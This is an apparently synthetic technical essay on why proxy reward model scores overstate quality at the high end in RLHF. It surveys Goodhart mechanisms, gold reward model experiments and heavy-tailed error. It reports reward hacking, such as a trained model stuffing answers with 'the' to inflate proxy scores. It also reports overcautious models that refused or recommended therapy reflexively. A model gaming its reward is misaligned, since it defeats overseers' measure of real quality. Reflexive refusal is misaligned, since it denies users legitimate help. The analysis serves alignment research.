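# Why gains in proxy reward model score should count for less at the high end

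## Reward model scores and what a utility function over them changes

Developers usually finish training a large language model by steering it towards the answers people prefer. The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Annotators compare pairs of answers, and a second network, the reward model, learns to predict their choices. The language model then learns to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. This score is a proxy for how good a response is, used because it would be too expensive to have people judge every response produced in training.

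The proxy score S is the sum V + X, where V is the true quality of the response by the standard the reward model was meant to capture and X is the error. Ordinary training gives every point of S the same weight, while a concave utility gives an additional point less weight when the score is already high. Whether such a utility is justified depends on how much true quality a high score predicts, and asking that properly requires knowing what the scores mean and how training uses them.

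### Where the scores come from

Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give a typical piece of preference data. A user asked who the South African president is. One model answered Jacob Zuma; another named Cyril Ramaphosa and suggested checking for recent changes, and the annotator preferred the second answer. The record holds a prompt, two responses and a choice, with no number attached to either response. The Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952, supplies the numbers by assuming that

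P(a preferred to b) = sigmoid(r(a) − r(b)), where sigmoid(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

The score of response a is r(a). Two responses with equal scores each win half the time. A lead of one point means a 73 percent chance of winning, and a lead of two points means 88 percent. To build the scorer, developers commonly take a pretrained language model, replace its output layer with one that produces a single number, and adjust the weights to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. Liu and colleagues note that in the simplest version, where the score is a weighted sum of fixed features, this training is logistic regression on the difference between the two responses' features.

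The formula uses only differences between scores, so adding 100 to the score of every response to one prompt leaves each predicted probability unchanged. The training data therefore cannot fix the level of the scores for that prompt, and an 8 on a request for a poem may not mean the same as an 8 on a tax question. In practice, the levels carry some information. In *Poolwise*, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) pooled responses to many prompts and kept the 30 percent with the highest scores. They then repeated the selection after subtracting from each score the average for its prompt, estimated from separate responses. For all six reward models tested, the second selection was less helpful, by 0.07 to 0.33 points on a scale from 0 to 4. But three of those models were trained on ratings of single responses, which do fix a level, and the Bradley-Terry objective does not guarantee useful levels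 in a model trained on pairs.

A constant added to the scores of all responses to a prompt cancels out when training uses raw scores. But *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (Wang, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) points out that any non-linear function of the score is sensitive to this arbitrary shift. The same response could land on the steep part of the curve for one prompt and on the flat part for another. A concave utility therefore needs a zero point for each prompt, such as the score of a reference response. The scores of 0, 1, 8 and 9 in the examples below are distances from such a point.

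### The training objective

Let π0 be the starting model and π the model after training. With a utility u over the score, the objective is to maximise

E[u(S)] − β KL(π‖π0).

The expectation is over responses from the trained model, and ordinary RLHF sets u(s) = s. The second term is the KL penalty, weighted by β. KL(π‖π0) is the average of log(π(y)/π0(y)) over the trained model's responses, and it grows as the trained model favours responses that the starting model would rarely give. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) shows that training needs a term like this because, without it, the best policy puts all its probability on the single highest-scoring response, even if the reward is perfect.

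With the penalty, the ideal solution is

π*(y) = π0(y) exp(u(S(y))/β) / Z,

where Z is whatever constant makes the probabilities add up to one. Each response keeps its starting probability, multiplied by exp(u/β). The form is old: *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces it to the Boltzmann distribution of statistical physics and to control theory, and remarks that the language model literature largely rediscovered it. The proof takes one step, which *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) sets out. Substituting π* into the objective turns it into β log Z − β KL(π‖π*). The first term does not depend on π. The divergence in the second is never negative and reaches zero only when π equals π*, so π* is the unique best choice.

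Dividing the solution for one response by the solution for another removes Z and leaves

π*(a)/π*(b) = π0(a)/π0(b) × exp((u(S(a)) − u(S(b)))/β).

With raw scores and β = 1, the probability of a response scoring 1 rises by a factor of e, about 2.7, relative to that of a response scoring 0. A response scoring 9 gains the same factor over one scoring 8. Yet by the Bradley-Terry formula, going from 0 to 1 raises the chance of beating the reference response from 50 to 73 percent, while going from 8 to 9 raises it from 99.97 to 99.99 percent. Wang and colleagues object that with raw scores the utility of an improvement never diminishes, and they propose a log-sigmoid utility instead. Win rates alone do not settle whether high-end gains should count for less, because a response can keep getting better long after it starts to beat the reference nearly every time.

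### What bending the scale changes

A utility function is concave when each additional point of score adds less utility than the one before. For example, under u(s) = √s, raising the score from 0 to 1 adds 1 to the utility, while raising it from 8 to 9 adds about 0.17. With β = 1, the first increase multiplies a response's relative probability by 2.7, as before, but the second multiplies it by only 1.19.

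Discounting every score by the same factor is equivalent to strengthening the penalty. If u(s) = s/2, every point is worth half as much, and the optimum is the same as for raw scores with β doubled. Adding a constant to u doesn't change the optimum, because Z absorbs it. Only the shape of u can make high scores count differently from low ones.

Applying an increasing function to the score, concave or not, does not change the ranking of responses. It therefore has no effect on best-of-N, which draws N responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, because the response that wins under S also wins under √S or S³. *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) makes this exact using each response's quantile q, the share of the starting model's responses to the same prompt that score below it. The quantile of the response that best-of-N returns has density N q^(N−1), whatever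 units the scores are in. At N = 64, about half of that density lies above the 99th percentile. Someone worried about extreme scores under best-of-N can lower N or change the ranking, but a concave utility over a single reward will have no effect. The same holds for training a model to imitate best-of-N, since in *Variational Best-of-N Alignment* (2024) the rewards enter the objective only through these quantiles.

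Applying a concave function to the score matters when score has to be traded against something else, such as a KL penalty or another reward. The factors of 2.7 and 1.19 show this for the KL penalty. For another reward, suppose a developer adds a helpfulness score to a harmlessness score, and one response gets 9 and 0 while another gets 4 and 4. Adding the raw scores favours the first response, 9 to 8, but adding their square roots favours the second, 4 to 3. The function also matters when the score is uncertain. An even gamble between 9 and 0 has an average raw score of 4.5, which beats a certain 4, but its average square root is 1.5, compared with 2 for the certain score.

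### Expected quality as the test

Which shape is right depends on what a high score predicts. The usual starting point is Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote in 1975 that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse" under pressure for control purposes. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) separates four mechanisms. In the simplest, regressional Goodhart, selecting for a proxy also selects for the difference between the proxy and the goal. The paper models the proxy as the goal plus normally distributed noise. Under this model, a response with a very high score probably has high quality but probably also an error in its favor, so its quality predictably falls short of its score. The other three mechanisms are extremal, where selection reaches unfamiliar territory; causal, where an intervention breaks the connection between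 proxy and goal; and adversarial, where another agent exploits the proxy. *Embedded Agency* (2019) illustrates the regressional form with a basketball team that picks its players by height alone, and observes that this form looks like the easiest to beat because one can "just use Bayes!"

Using Bayes here means replacing the score with the quality one should expect given the score. Define the expected-quality curve as G(s) = E[V | S = s], the average true quality of the starting model's responses whose proxy score is s. Now suppose that training reweights the starting model's responses only through their scores, so that π(y) = π0(y) w(S(y)) for some function w. Two responses with the same score have their probabilities multiplied by the same factor. The mixture of good and bad responses at that score is therefore what it was before training, and its average quality is still G(s). Training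 has changed only how often each score occurs. Averaging over the scores gives

E[V] = E[G(S)],

with both averages taken under the trained model.

The right utility is therefore G, up to scale (if β changes with it) and shift. A developer would like to maximise E[V] − β KL(π‖π0) but sees only scores. For every model that reweights through the score, this quantity equals E[G(S)] − β KL(π‖π0), which is the training objective with u = G. Its solution multiplies each starting probability by exp(G/β). That is itself a reweighting through the score, so no other model that reweights through the score can do better. By the one-step proof above, using another utility lowers this objective by β times the KL divergence from the model that utility produces to the one G produces. G is as much of V as the score reveals, so a developer who could see V itself could do better still. *How to post-train on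 a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) uses the fact that the objective scored by true reward is highest when training tilts the model by the true reward.

V must be on a scale whose average is worth maximising. If people care less about the tenth unit of real improvement than about the first, V should reflect that, and G will curve accordingly. Because the baseline of a score isn't fixed across prompts, G makes sense only for one prompt at a time or for scores measured relative to a reference response.

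The utility should be concave at the high end where the slope of G decreases. Suppose responses scoring 0, 1, 8 and 9 have average qualities of 0, 0.9, 5 and 5.1. Going from 0 to 1 adds nine times as much quality as going from 8 to 9, so the utility should give it more weight. If the averages are instead 0, 0.5, 4 and 4.5, the top score is twice the quality it predicts, which is a large regressional shortfall, but both steps add the same quality. This warrants a constant discount, which a larger β already provides. High scores can therefore overstate quality without justifying a concave utility. If G rises and then goes flat, the utility should be capped, and if G steepens, high scores should count for more than their face value.

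If G falls at high scores, any increasing utility is wrong there. In a stylised case from Dandapanthula and colleagues, the starting model gives a bad output with small probability, good outputs have true reward 0 and bad ones −1, and the automated judge mistakenly scores the bad ones higher. If one output in 10,000 is bad and the judge scores bad outputs 1 point above good ones, its mean squared error on the starting model's outputs is 0.0004, and a sample of a thousand would most likely contain no bad output. Yet the ideal optimum of training on the judge's raw score with β = 0.1 produces bad outputs about 69 percent of the time. An increasing concave utility could slow this shift but would still reward bad outputs. Using G as the utility would make them less frequent, because G is 0 at the lower score and −1 at the higher. But it is hard to learn that G has this shape from a sample with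 few or no outputs at the higher score.

Plots of human-rated quality against KL divergence are a poor guide to the shape of G, the function relating quality to score. *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings* (Choi, Nam and Lee, 2026) shows that under a gentle reweighting by exp(tS), with t small, the gain in quality at divergence d is approximately A√d + Bd, where A measures how closely quality and score move together. The square root term flattens whatever the shape of G, because each further point of score takes more divergence. If scores are normally distributed with standard deviation 1, raising the average by 1 point takes a divergence of 0.5, 2 points take 2, and 3 points take 4.5. With these scores, a straight-line G makes B zero, and quality still flattens against divergence even though every point of score is worth as much as the last.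 A concave G makes B negative. Plotting quality against score shows the shape of G directly, without the need to separate these two effects.

The argument assumes that the link between score and quality is the same as under the starting model. Best-of-N preserves this link because it chooses among the starting model's own responses by score alone. The ideal optimum of the KL-penalised objective also preserves it. Training a real network may not, because gradient updates can favour one way of earning a 9 over another. If they favour the way that depends on the reward model's errors, the quality of a 9 drops below G(9). In a small training experiment by Choi and colleagues, which used a separate reward model in place of human raters, the realised gain was about half of what the ideal reweighting would have given at the same KL divergence.

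## Gaussian error and the gold reward model experiments

In the simplest model of a reward model's errors, a response's true quality V is normally distributed with mean m, and the error X is normally distributed with mean 0 and independent of V. This is the textbook case of regressional Goodhart, and it gives an exact formula for the expected-quality curve G.

### A constant discount

Someone who sees a score s has to decide how much of it to credit to quality and how much to luck. A response of quality v gets the score s only if its error was s − v. By Bayes' rule, the probability density of v given s is therefore proportional to

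exp(−(v − m)²/(2 var(V))) × exp(−(s − v)²/(2 var(X))).

The exponent is quadratic in v, so quality given the score is again normally distributed. Completing the square gives its mean:

G(s) = m + k(s − m), where k = var(V)/(var(V) + var(X)).

If the variances are equal and m is 0, then k is 0.5. At a score of 4, the predicted quality is 2, and the other 2 points are probably error that happened to raise the score. At a score of 5, the predicted quality is 2.5. The gap between score and predicted quality grows as the score rises, but each extra point of score always adds 0.5 to the predicted quality.

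Quality rises with score at the same steady rate under best-of-N. With both variances equal to 1, the best of 100 responses has an average score of about 3.5 and an average quality of about 1.8. For the best of 10,000, the averages are about 5.4 and 2.7. Half of the added score is real improvement, as it was for the first 100 draws.

The right utility is therefore a straight line with slope k, which has the same optimum as raw scores with the weight of the KL penalty raised from β to β/k. Leaving out this discount can eliminate the net gain from training. For example, if both variances and β are 1, ideal training on raw scores raises the average score by 2 and the average quality by 1, at a KL divergence of 1, so the penalty cancels the gain in quality. Training on half the score raises quality by 0.5 at a divergence of 0.25, for a net gain of 0.25, the most that training on the score can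 achieve. A developer who ignores the errors trains too hard, but a larger KL penalty fixes this completely, so regressional Goodhart alone gives no reason for a concave utility.

### Where Gaussian error bends the curve

The straight line depends on quality being normally distributed as well as error. If the error stays normal and independent while quality follows some other distribution, G can bend. Gui and colleagues give the general rule for its slope:

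G′(s) = Var(V given S = s)/var(X).

We can see why by expanding the square in the second factor of the density above. The only term that contains both s and v is exp(sv/var(X)), so raising the score by a small amount h multiplies the weight on each possible quality v by exp(hv/var(X)), which favours higher values. If only one quality is plausible at that score, this reweighting leaves the average unchanged. The wider the range of plausible qualities, the more the average rises.

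In the fully Gaussian case, the remaining variance is the same at every score, and dividing it by var(X) gives k again. If quality has another distribution but the error is still independent and Gaussian, the curve flattens, and further points lose their value, only where a high score already leaves little doubt about quality. People who distrust high scores usually have the opposite in mind, that the score has become unreliable.

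Right-or-wrong answers are a good example. Suppose that half of a model's responses are correct (V = 1), half are wrong (V = 0), and the error has variance 1. The density of the score s is proportional to exp(−(s − 1)²/2) among correct responses and to exp(−s²/2) among wrong ones. The ratio of the two is exp(s − 0.5), so

G(s) = sigmoid(s − 0.5).

| Score | Expected quality | Slope of G |
|---|---|---|
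| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 2.5 | 0.88 | 0.105 |
| 4.5 | 0.98 | 0.018 |
| 6.5 | 0.998 | 0.0025 |

Raising the proxy score from 0.5 to 2.5 adds 0.38 to expected quality, while raising it from 4.5 to 6.5 adds less than 0.02. This supports using a concave utility at high scores. The gains shrink because quality has a ceiling, as a response cannot be better than correct. With the same errors and no ceiling, expected quality rose in a straight line with the proxy score.

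The score at which the curve starts to flatten depends on how common good responses are. If only one response in 100 is correct, the formula becomes sigmoid(s − 5.1), and the expected qualities at scores of 2.5, 4.5 and 6.5 are 0.07, 0.36 and 0.80. The step from 4.5 to 6.5 now adds more expected quality than the step from 2.5 to 4.5. On a hard problem, a utility that flattened at 3 would ignore differences in the range of scores that best separates right answers from wrong ones.

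Under independent Gaussian error, G can flatten but cannot fall, because a variance is never negative. Gui and colleagues extend this result to every independent error whose density has a concave logarithm, which excludes heavy-tailed errors.

### The gold reward model experiments

Checking this against real reward models requires a measure of true quality, and collecting enough human judgements is expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) instead used a large reward model in place of human judges. This "gold" model had 6 billion parameters and came from InstructGPT, an early OpenAI assistant trained with RLHF. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always preferring the one with the higher gold score. The researchers set aside a tenth of the pairs for validation and used the rest to train proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion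 parameters. They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter language model against each proxy and recorded both the proxy and gold scores. All of these models belong to the GPT-3 generation and are small by today's standards.

Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. For best-of-N, the gold score closely followed

R = d(a − bd),

and for reinforcement learning it followed

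R = d(a − b log d),

where R is measured from the starting model's average and the constants a and b differ between methods and proxies. Both curves rise and then fall. Setting the derivative to zero puts the best-of-N peak at d = a/(2b), where the gold score is a²/(4b). (The caption to the paper's plot of predicted peak scores gives a/(2b), which is the distance to the peak and not its height.) The reinforcement learning peak is at d = exp(a/b − 1), and its height is b times that distance. According to the best-of-N formula, the whole gain is gone at twice the peak distance, or four times the KL divergence.

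Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using data up to N = 1,000, a KL divergence of about 6. They then ran the experiment up to N = 60,000, a divergence of about 10, and the formula predicted the new results well. The reinforcement learning formula is less reliable near a divergence of zero, where its slope is infinite. In both formulas b was smaller for larger proxies, so their gold scores held up better under optimization. More training data also helped, though proxies of every size were barely better than chance with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. The gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence with a language model of 6 billion parameters as with one of 1.2 billion.

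The curve of quality against KL divergence flattens even when G is a straight line, so we can't infer the shape of G from these formulas alone. But Gao and colleagues also plotted gold score against proxy score, and the gold score rose and then fell there too. Best-of-N and reinforcement learning produced similar curves on that plot, although reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence to reach the same proxy score.

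The best-of-N result is especially informative because best-of-N preserves the starting model's link between score and quality. If G never fell as the score rose, a larger N could not lower average quality. The decline therefore means that G fell at high scores for at least some prompts.

One of the paper's sample questions, a riddle about what is full of holes but still holds water, shows what this can look like. With a proxy of 12 million parameters, the best of 10 responses was "A sponge" (proxy score 0.23, gold score 0.48). The best of 100 was a sentence about a tornado full of sharp debris (proxy 0.90, gold −0.34), and the best of 30,000 was a pothole (proxy 0.95, gold 0.55). Gao and colleagues note that single questions follow the trend much less cleanly than averages do. The gold model also rated the pothole above the sponge, which few people would. The experiments measure how a proxy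 drifts from another reward model, and Gao and colleagues say the main thing their design leaves out is the further gap between labels and what people actually want.

The paper also derives the linear result for normal quality and independent error. The result is exact if the error is normal and approximate if the error stays within a narrow range. If this were the only mechanism, the gold score would always rise with the proxy score. Since the gold score eventually fell, Gao and colleagues concluded that either the noise has some other distribution or another form of Goodhart's law is at work. They attribute the decline, and most of the constant b, to extremal Goodhart, in which optimisation reaches responses unlike those the reward model learned from. For example, if longer answers are always better in the training data, the proxy may go on rewarding length beyond the point where it helps.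 The constant a is smaller than the slope of the proxy score, and they attribute the difference to regressional Goodhart. This division is an interpretation of the fitted curves, since the experiments did not vary the two mechanisms separately.

If the interpretation is right, a constant discount addresses only the smaller problem. The KL penalty experiments also suggest this. With a stronger penalty, training settled at a lower KL divergence, but the gold score at any given divergence was no better than without a penalty. Like early stopping, a penalty can keep training from going past the peak gold score, but it did not raise the peak in these runs. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may be sensitive to their training settings.

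Collecting new labels should help more. Suppose developers collect fresh comparisons and retrain the reward model in each of r rounds, a and b stay the same, and the distances d add up across rounds. The reinforcement learning formula then predicts a final gold score higher by bd log r. This gain comes entirely from the term responsible for the decline, and the regressional shortfall remains. Gao and colleagues did not test this prediction.

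### Preference models at high scores

Some evidence from human labels was already available. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) trained reward models (which they call preference models) of up to 52 billion parameters on choices made by crowdworkers. They measured accuracy as how often a model gave the crowdworker's preferred response the higher score. Among pairs in which both responses scored above a threshold, accuracy fell as the threshold rose. The final model's accuracy was 74 percent on responses from their early language models, 70 percent on responses that an earlier reward model had selected, and 67 percent on responses from models trained with RLHF.

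Bai and colleagues give three reasons why accuracy drops as the score threshold rises. Good responses are harder to tell apart, the training data contains fewer of them, and two high-scoring responses tend to have similar scores. The third reason would apply even if G were a straight line. In the Gaussian model with both variances equal to 1, the higher-scoring of two random responses is the better one 75 percent of the time. If both responses score above 4, this falls to about 58 percent because their scores are usually close together, but each point is still worth exactly 0.5. Falling accuracy among high-scoring pairs is therefore weak evidence for a concave utility.

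Another experiment by Bai and colleagues is harder to reconcile with a straight line. They split their comparisons in half and trained one preference model on each half. They then trained language models to raise the first preference model's score and used the second as a check. The two scores agreed closely until about 150,000 training samples, after which the first rose above the second. With independent Gaussian errors, the second score should lag by a constant fraction of the gain from the start. Close agreement followed by a widening gap suggests instead that gains in the first score reflected nearly equal real gains early on and smaller ones later. The experiment can't show how much less the later gains were worth to people, since both preference models learned from the same kind of data and may share mistakes. When crowdworkers compared successive versions of a model during training,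 they did find improvement, but the amounts did not match the predictions from the scores.

Bai and colleagues also describe how over-optimised models behaved. Earlier in the project, many of their models gave the same exaggerated answers to anything remotely sensitive, such as recommending therapy to users who expressed any displeasure. These models had harmlessness scores at the upper end of the range in the training data. This was partly because of how the team collected that data. Crowdworkers tried to provoke harmful behaviour and picked the more harmful of two responses. The data therefore had many examples of what to avoid but few sophisticated answers to difficult requests, and a flat refusal was enough to get a very high score.

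Bai and colleagues concluded from the fall in accuracy that further training should bring diminishing returns once scores are high. They still used the raw score as the reward, as earlier work had done, but remarked that there was "no good reason" to do so. They suggested that it might be better to penalise bad behaviour more strongly, which is one effect of a concave utility. They tried collecting more labels at the high end instead, using responses from their latest models. In a controlled experiment, they trained one model with about 44,000 of the original comparisons and another with an equally large mixture that included newer, higher-scoring responses. Crowdworkers preferred the second model. At least part of the weakness at high scores therefore came from missing data, which a utility function can't supply.

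### Why quality falls

A model with independent Gaussian error cannot produce the decline that Gao and colleagues found. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) show more generally in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that if the error is independent of quality and light-tailed, as Gaussian error is, and quality has no upper limit, then average quality under ideal training grows without bound as the KL penalty shrinks towards zero. The open reward models they tested appeared to be light-tailed, so they suspect that the independence assumption fails. Their probable explanation, which they say needs more research, is that responses with large errors may have features that raise the reward model's score but that people dislike, so that selecting for error also selects for worse responses. They also allow that OpenAI's reward models may have had heavy-tailed errors, or that a better search might find heavy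 tails in the open models.

A plain correlation between error and quality is not enough to explain a rise followed by a fall. If V and X are jointly normal with covariance c, then G is still a straight line, now with slope

(var(V) + c)/(var(V) + var(X) + 2c).

If c is negative enough, the slope becomes negative, but then higher scores predict worse responses from the start. For quality to rise and then fall as the score increases, the relationship between error and quality has to change.

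Kwa and colleagues give an example in which expected quality falls as the score rises, even though neither quality nor error is heavy-tailed. Quality is normal with mean 0 and variance 1. Responses with quality between −1 and 1 have normal errors with mean 0 and variance 4, and all other responses have no error, so the score is right on average at every level of quality. A response with no error can only score 4 if its quality is 4, which is extremely rare. An ordinary response with a large error is much more common. Working out G for this example gives an expected quality of about 0.87 at a score of 2, 0.45 at a score of 3 and 0.29 at a score of 4. If every response had an error variance of 4, expected quality would instead rise in a straight line from 0.4 to 0.8 over the same range. At extreme scores, expected quality slowly climbs back towards 1, rather than tending to 0 as Kwa and colleagues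 state, because the best of the ordinary responses need the smallest errors to reach a given score. Their point still holds, because expected quality would grow without limit if errors were independent of quality. Gui and colleagues prove a more general result of this kind, in which Gaussian errors that are largest for bad responses can make best-of-N worse than picking at random.

Real reward models' errors depend on the kind of response. In one test by Bai and colleagues, someone asked how US presidential elections work, and the preference model scored a thorough-sounding explanation with subtle mistakes well above an honest admission of not knowing. Scoring errors like this do not average out as scores rise, because a confident tone raises the score whether or not the content is right.

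This kind of dependence is enough to explain the decline under best-of-N. Each proxy in Gao and colleagues' experiments was trained on at most 180,000 responses, spread over a wide range of prompts, while best-of-60,000 picks the response with the highest proxy score out of 60,000 for a single prompt. The starting model produces such responses so rarely that the proxy's training data would hardly have covered them.

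Reinforcement learning can also change the relationship between proxy score and response quality. Each update starts from the language model that the previous update produced, so a kind of response that the starting model would almost never give can become common during training. A curve measured before training would not show how good such responses are at a given score.

These two problems call for different remedies. If G turns down within the starting model's responses, the best increasing utility rises with G and flattens before the downturn, which gives it a concave shape with a cap. Reshaping the score has no effect on best-of-N, so the remedy there is to use a smaller N. If training has changed what a given score means, a cap still limits the reward for pushing the score higher, but it rewards a 5 earned with a trick as much as a 5 earned by a good response. Developers then need new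 labels on the trained model's responses.

### How the peak moves with the amount of data

Gao and colleagues found no simple rule for the effect of data size. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) studied this question with newer models in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. Their gold model has 70 billion parameters. Their proxies are built on Alibaba's Qwen3 language models and have 0.6, 1.7 or 4 billion parameters. They trained the proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, then tested them on 128 new prompts with 8,192 responses each. For each proxy, they recorded the highest gold score that best-of-N reached at any N.

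This peak grew roughly in proportion to √log M, where M is the number of comparisons. For the smallest proxy, √log M explained 99.2 percent of the variation, while growth in proportion to M explained 57 percent. Growth in proportion to log M fitted almost as well, at 99.0 percent, and slightly better when the labels contained random noise, so the square root is not firmly established for that proxy. With the larger proxies and noiseless labels, the square root did fit better. In either case, the peak rises slowly as M increases. Increasing M from 600 to 300,000 raises √log M by only 40 percent.

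The theory behind the formula uses normally distributed quality, as in the linear case, but replaces random error with limited information. Suppose that the developer has M comparisons, that a fraction p of all responses is relevant to a given prompt, and that the KL divergence may not exceed K. If σ is the standard deviation of quality, the gain in average quality can be at most

σ √(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

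The first limit comes from the KL budget. The second arises because M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses. The developer knows nothing about responses outside the comparisons, so choosing one of them gives average quality. The logarithm appears because the best of n normal draws is roughly σ√(2 log n) above the mean. Once K exceeds about log(pM), extra divergence can raise the proxy score but not the achievable quality, so Aouad and colleagues recommend increasing the KL budget in step with log(pM).

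The theory sets an upper limit on the achievable result but doesn't describe how fast quality falls when a developer optimises too far. The experiments used a reward model in place of people. They also reweighted fixed sets of responses instead of training a language model, so they leave out the new responses that reinforcement learning can discover. Within those limits, the results suggest that the point where more optimisation stops improving quality depends on the reward model's training data. A cap or bend that suits one reward model may therefore come too early for a successor trained on more comparisons.

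## Heavy-tailed error: when an extreme score says little about quality

When the error is Gaussian with a fixed variance, every extra point of proxy score predicts the same amount of extra quality. A small change to that model makes expected quality fall at high scores. Suppose quality V is again normal with mean 0 and variance 1, and the error X is independent of it. In 99 percent of responses, the error is normal with variance 1. In the other 1 percent, it is normal with variance 100, perhaps because the reward model handles the format of those responses badly.

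### A rare large error

Among responses with the small error, scores have variance 2, and a score of s predicts a quality of s/2. Among responses with the large error, scores have variance 101, and a score of s predicts a quality of only s/101. Bayes' rule gives the odds that a response scoring s has the large error:

odds(s) = (0.01/0.99) × √(2/101) × exp(s²/4 − s²/202).

If q is the corresponding probability, then

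G(s) = (1 − q) × s/2 + q × s/101.

| Score | Chance of the large error | Expected quality |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.4% | 1.00 |
| 3 | 1.3% | 1.48 |
| 4.3 | 12% | 1.90 |
| 5 | 39% | 1.53 |
| 6 | 91% | 0.34 |
| 8 | 99.99% | 0.08 |

Expected quality peaks near a score of 4.3 and then drops quickly. A score of 6 is more than four standard deviations above the mean with the small error but only 0.6 above it with the large error, so it is about 950 times as likely with the large error. Small errors are 99 times as common, so the odds are still nearly 10 to 1 that a response scoring 6 has the large error. In that case, the score gives almost no information about quality, because an error with a standard deviation of 10 is much larger than quality differences of 1 or 2 points.

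Cunningham (2024), in *Too Much Good News is Bad News*, gives the example of a website experiment. A 2 percent improvement with a 1 percent margin of error is persuasive, but a 50 percent improvement with the same margin probably means the experiment was set up incorrectly. Statisticians have long studied this pattern, which Cunningham traces to a 1961 paper by Bruno de Finetti on how a Bayesian should treat outliers.

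The fall in G makes a large difference to training. With only Gaussian error of variance 1, the right utility was half the score, and at β = 1 ideal training raised average quality by 0.5 at a KL divergence of 0.25. If a developer uses the same utility when rare large errors are also present, 99.96 percent of the trained model's responses have the large error. Average quality still rises by 0.5, but the divergence is about 17, so the penalty far exceeds the gain. If the developer instead uses half the score up to a score of 3 and gives no extra credit for higher scores, only 1.6 percent of responses have the large error, and average quality rises by 0.46 at a divergence of 0.23. The net gain is then nearly as large as it was without the rare errors.

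The cap should be near 3 rather than at the peak of 4.3. A cap gives every response above it the same utility, so it should go where the average quality of all those responses is highest. That average reaches its maximum of about 1.45 when the cap is just below 3. A cap at 4.3 does worse because about three quarters of the responses scoring above 4.3 have the large error.

### Unlimited scores at almost no KL divergence

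The error in this example is a mixture of two normal distributions, so its tail is normal, not heavy, and G starts rising again at a score of about 7.5. It then rises by only 1/101 per point, so it would not return to 1.90 until the score reached about 192. With a heavy-tailed error, the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential, and even the KL penalty can fail.

Kwa and colleagues prove that if the starting model's scores are heavy-tailed with a finite mean, some policy has an average score above any chosen number and a KL divergence below any chosen positive number. The proof builds such a policy by moving a small amount of probability onto responses that score above a very high level t. If it gives those responses a total probability of c/t, the average score rises by at least about c. The divergence is at most about

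(c/t) × log(1/P(S > t)).

For a heavy-tailed score, the logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the divergence shrinks to zero as t increases.

Suppose that P(S > t) = 1/t³ at high scores. A policy that gives scores above 1,000 a total probability of 1 percent raises the average score by about 15, at a divergence of 0.15. A policy that gives scores above 1,000,000 a total probability of 0.001 percent raises the average by the same amount, at a divergence of about 0.0003. If scores were normally distributed with standard deviation 1, an increase of 15 would require a divergence of 112.5. No choice of β fixes the objective in the heavy-tailed case, because the average score can grow without limit while the penalty stays near zero.

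These policies barely change the model's usual behaviour. If quality lies between 0 and 1, moving 0.001 percent of the probability can change average quality by at most 0.00001. Kwa and colleagues prove that if quality is unbounded but light-tailed, average quality still cannot stay above its starting level as the divergence goes to zero. This result does not require error and quality to be independent, but the blog post *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty* adds that it gives no guarantee if true quality is also heavy-tailed. The result applies to language models because the reward depends only on the finished text, so next-token probabilities can reproduce any reweighting of whole responses.

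Training may not find these policies. Kwa and colleagues note that many other kinds of policy also score highly, and that which kind results depends on how training proceeds. However, they think low quality is likely when developers hold the KL divergence at a fixed target. In their informal argument, a model can change the quality of its responses, how often it exploits an error, and how large the exploited errors are. Exploiting larger errors raises the average score without increasing the divergence if the model exploits them less often or lets ordinary quality fall. Once the score is large, giving up quality lowers it less than exploiting errors less often does.

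Kwa and colleagues also produced the failure deliberately. They trained Pythia 1B, a small open language model, and treated a reward model's score as true quality. The proxy reward was that score plus a heavy-tailed error based on how often the word "the" appeared. They adjusted the KL penalty during training to keep the divergence near a target. Midway through training, the text was reasonable but used "the" more than usual. Later, the model filled its answers with the word, and proxy scores passed one billion. The heavy tail was artificial, and they say that clipping the rewards would have prevented the result.

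Another way to block the failure is to replace the KL penalty. KL divergence uses only the logarithm of the probability ratio, so a huge ratio on a very rare response adds little to the penalty. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes penalising Rényi divergence, which gives large ratios more weight. At order 2, it is the logarithm of the average ratio. For the two policies above, this is about 11.5 and 18.4, so moving probability further into the tail now increases the penalty. Zhang and colleagues prove that a limit on this kind of divergence keeps the average score finite for a broad class of heavy-tailed rewards. In their experiments, penalising it also kept proxy scores closer to gold scores than a KL penalty did. The theorem limits how far the score can rise, but it does not make a given score better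 evidence of quality.

### Light-tailed error under the KL penalty

With independent light-tailed error, by contrast, average quality keeps growing as the KL penalty shrinks, as Kwa and colleagues showed. The reason is that ideal training on raw scores multiplies each response's probability by

exp((V + X)/β) = exp(V/β) × exp(X/β).

When V and X are independent, the second factor has no effect on the distribution of quality. The first factor favours better responses, more strongly as β falls. This is also why average quality rose by 0.5 in the first example even when almost every response had the large error. The errors did not reduce the gain in quality, but they meant that achieving it required far more KL divergence.

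This argument requires the average of exp(X/β) to be finite for every positive β, a stronger condition than Kwa and colleagues state. Gaussian error satisfies it. Laplace error, whose density falls off as exp(−|x|/b) for some scale b, is light-tailed by their definition, but the average is infinite when β ≤ b. The objective then has no optimum, so the theorem holds as β approaches 0 only if "light-tailed" means lighter than every exponential.

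### Selecting ever higher scores

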